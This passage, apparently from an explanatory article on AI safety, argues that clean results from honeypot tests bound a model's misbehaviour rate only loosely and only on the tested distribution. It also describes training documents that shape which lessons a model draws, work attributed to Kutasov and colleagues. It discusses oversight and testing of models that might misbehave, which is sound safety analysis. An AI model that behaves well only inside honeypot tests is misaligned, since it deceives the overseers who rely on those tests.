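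Average error is a poor measure of safety as well. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent honeypot runs, its rate of misbehaviour on that distribution of honeypots is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A model that acts millions of times a day could stay below that rate and still take thousands of harmful actions daily, and the bound doesn't apply to other situations.

The documents and explanations have no close equivalent in ERM, which learns only from the loss on its examples. They seem to change which of several possible lessons a model draws from its examples, much as an inductive bias does. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why this works, and have tested it mainly on small and medium-sized models.
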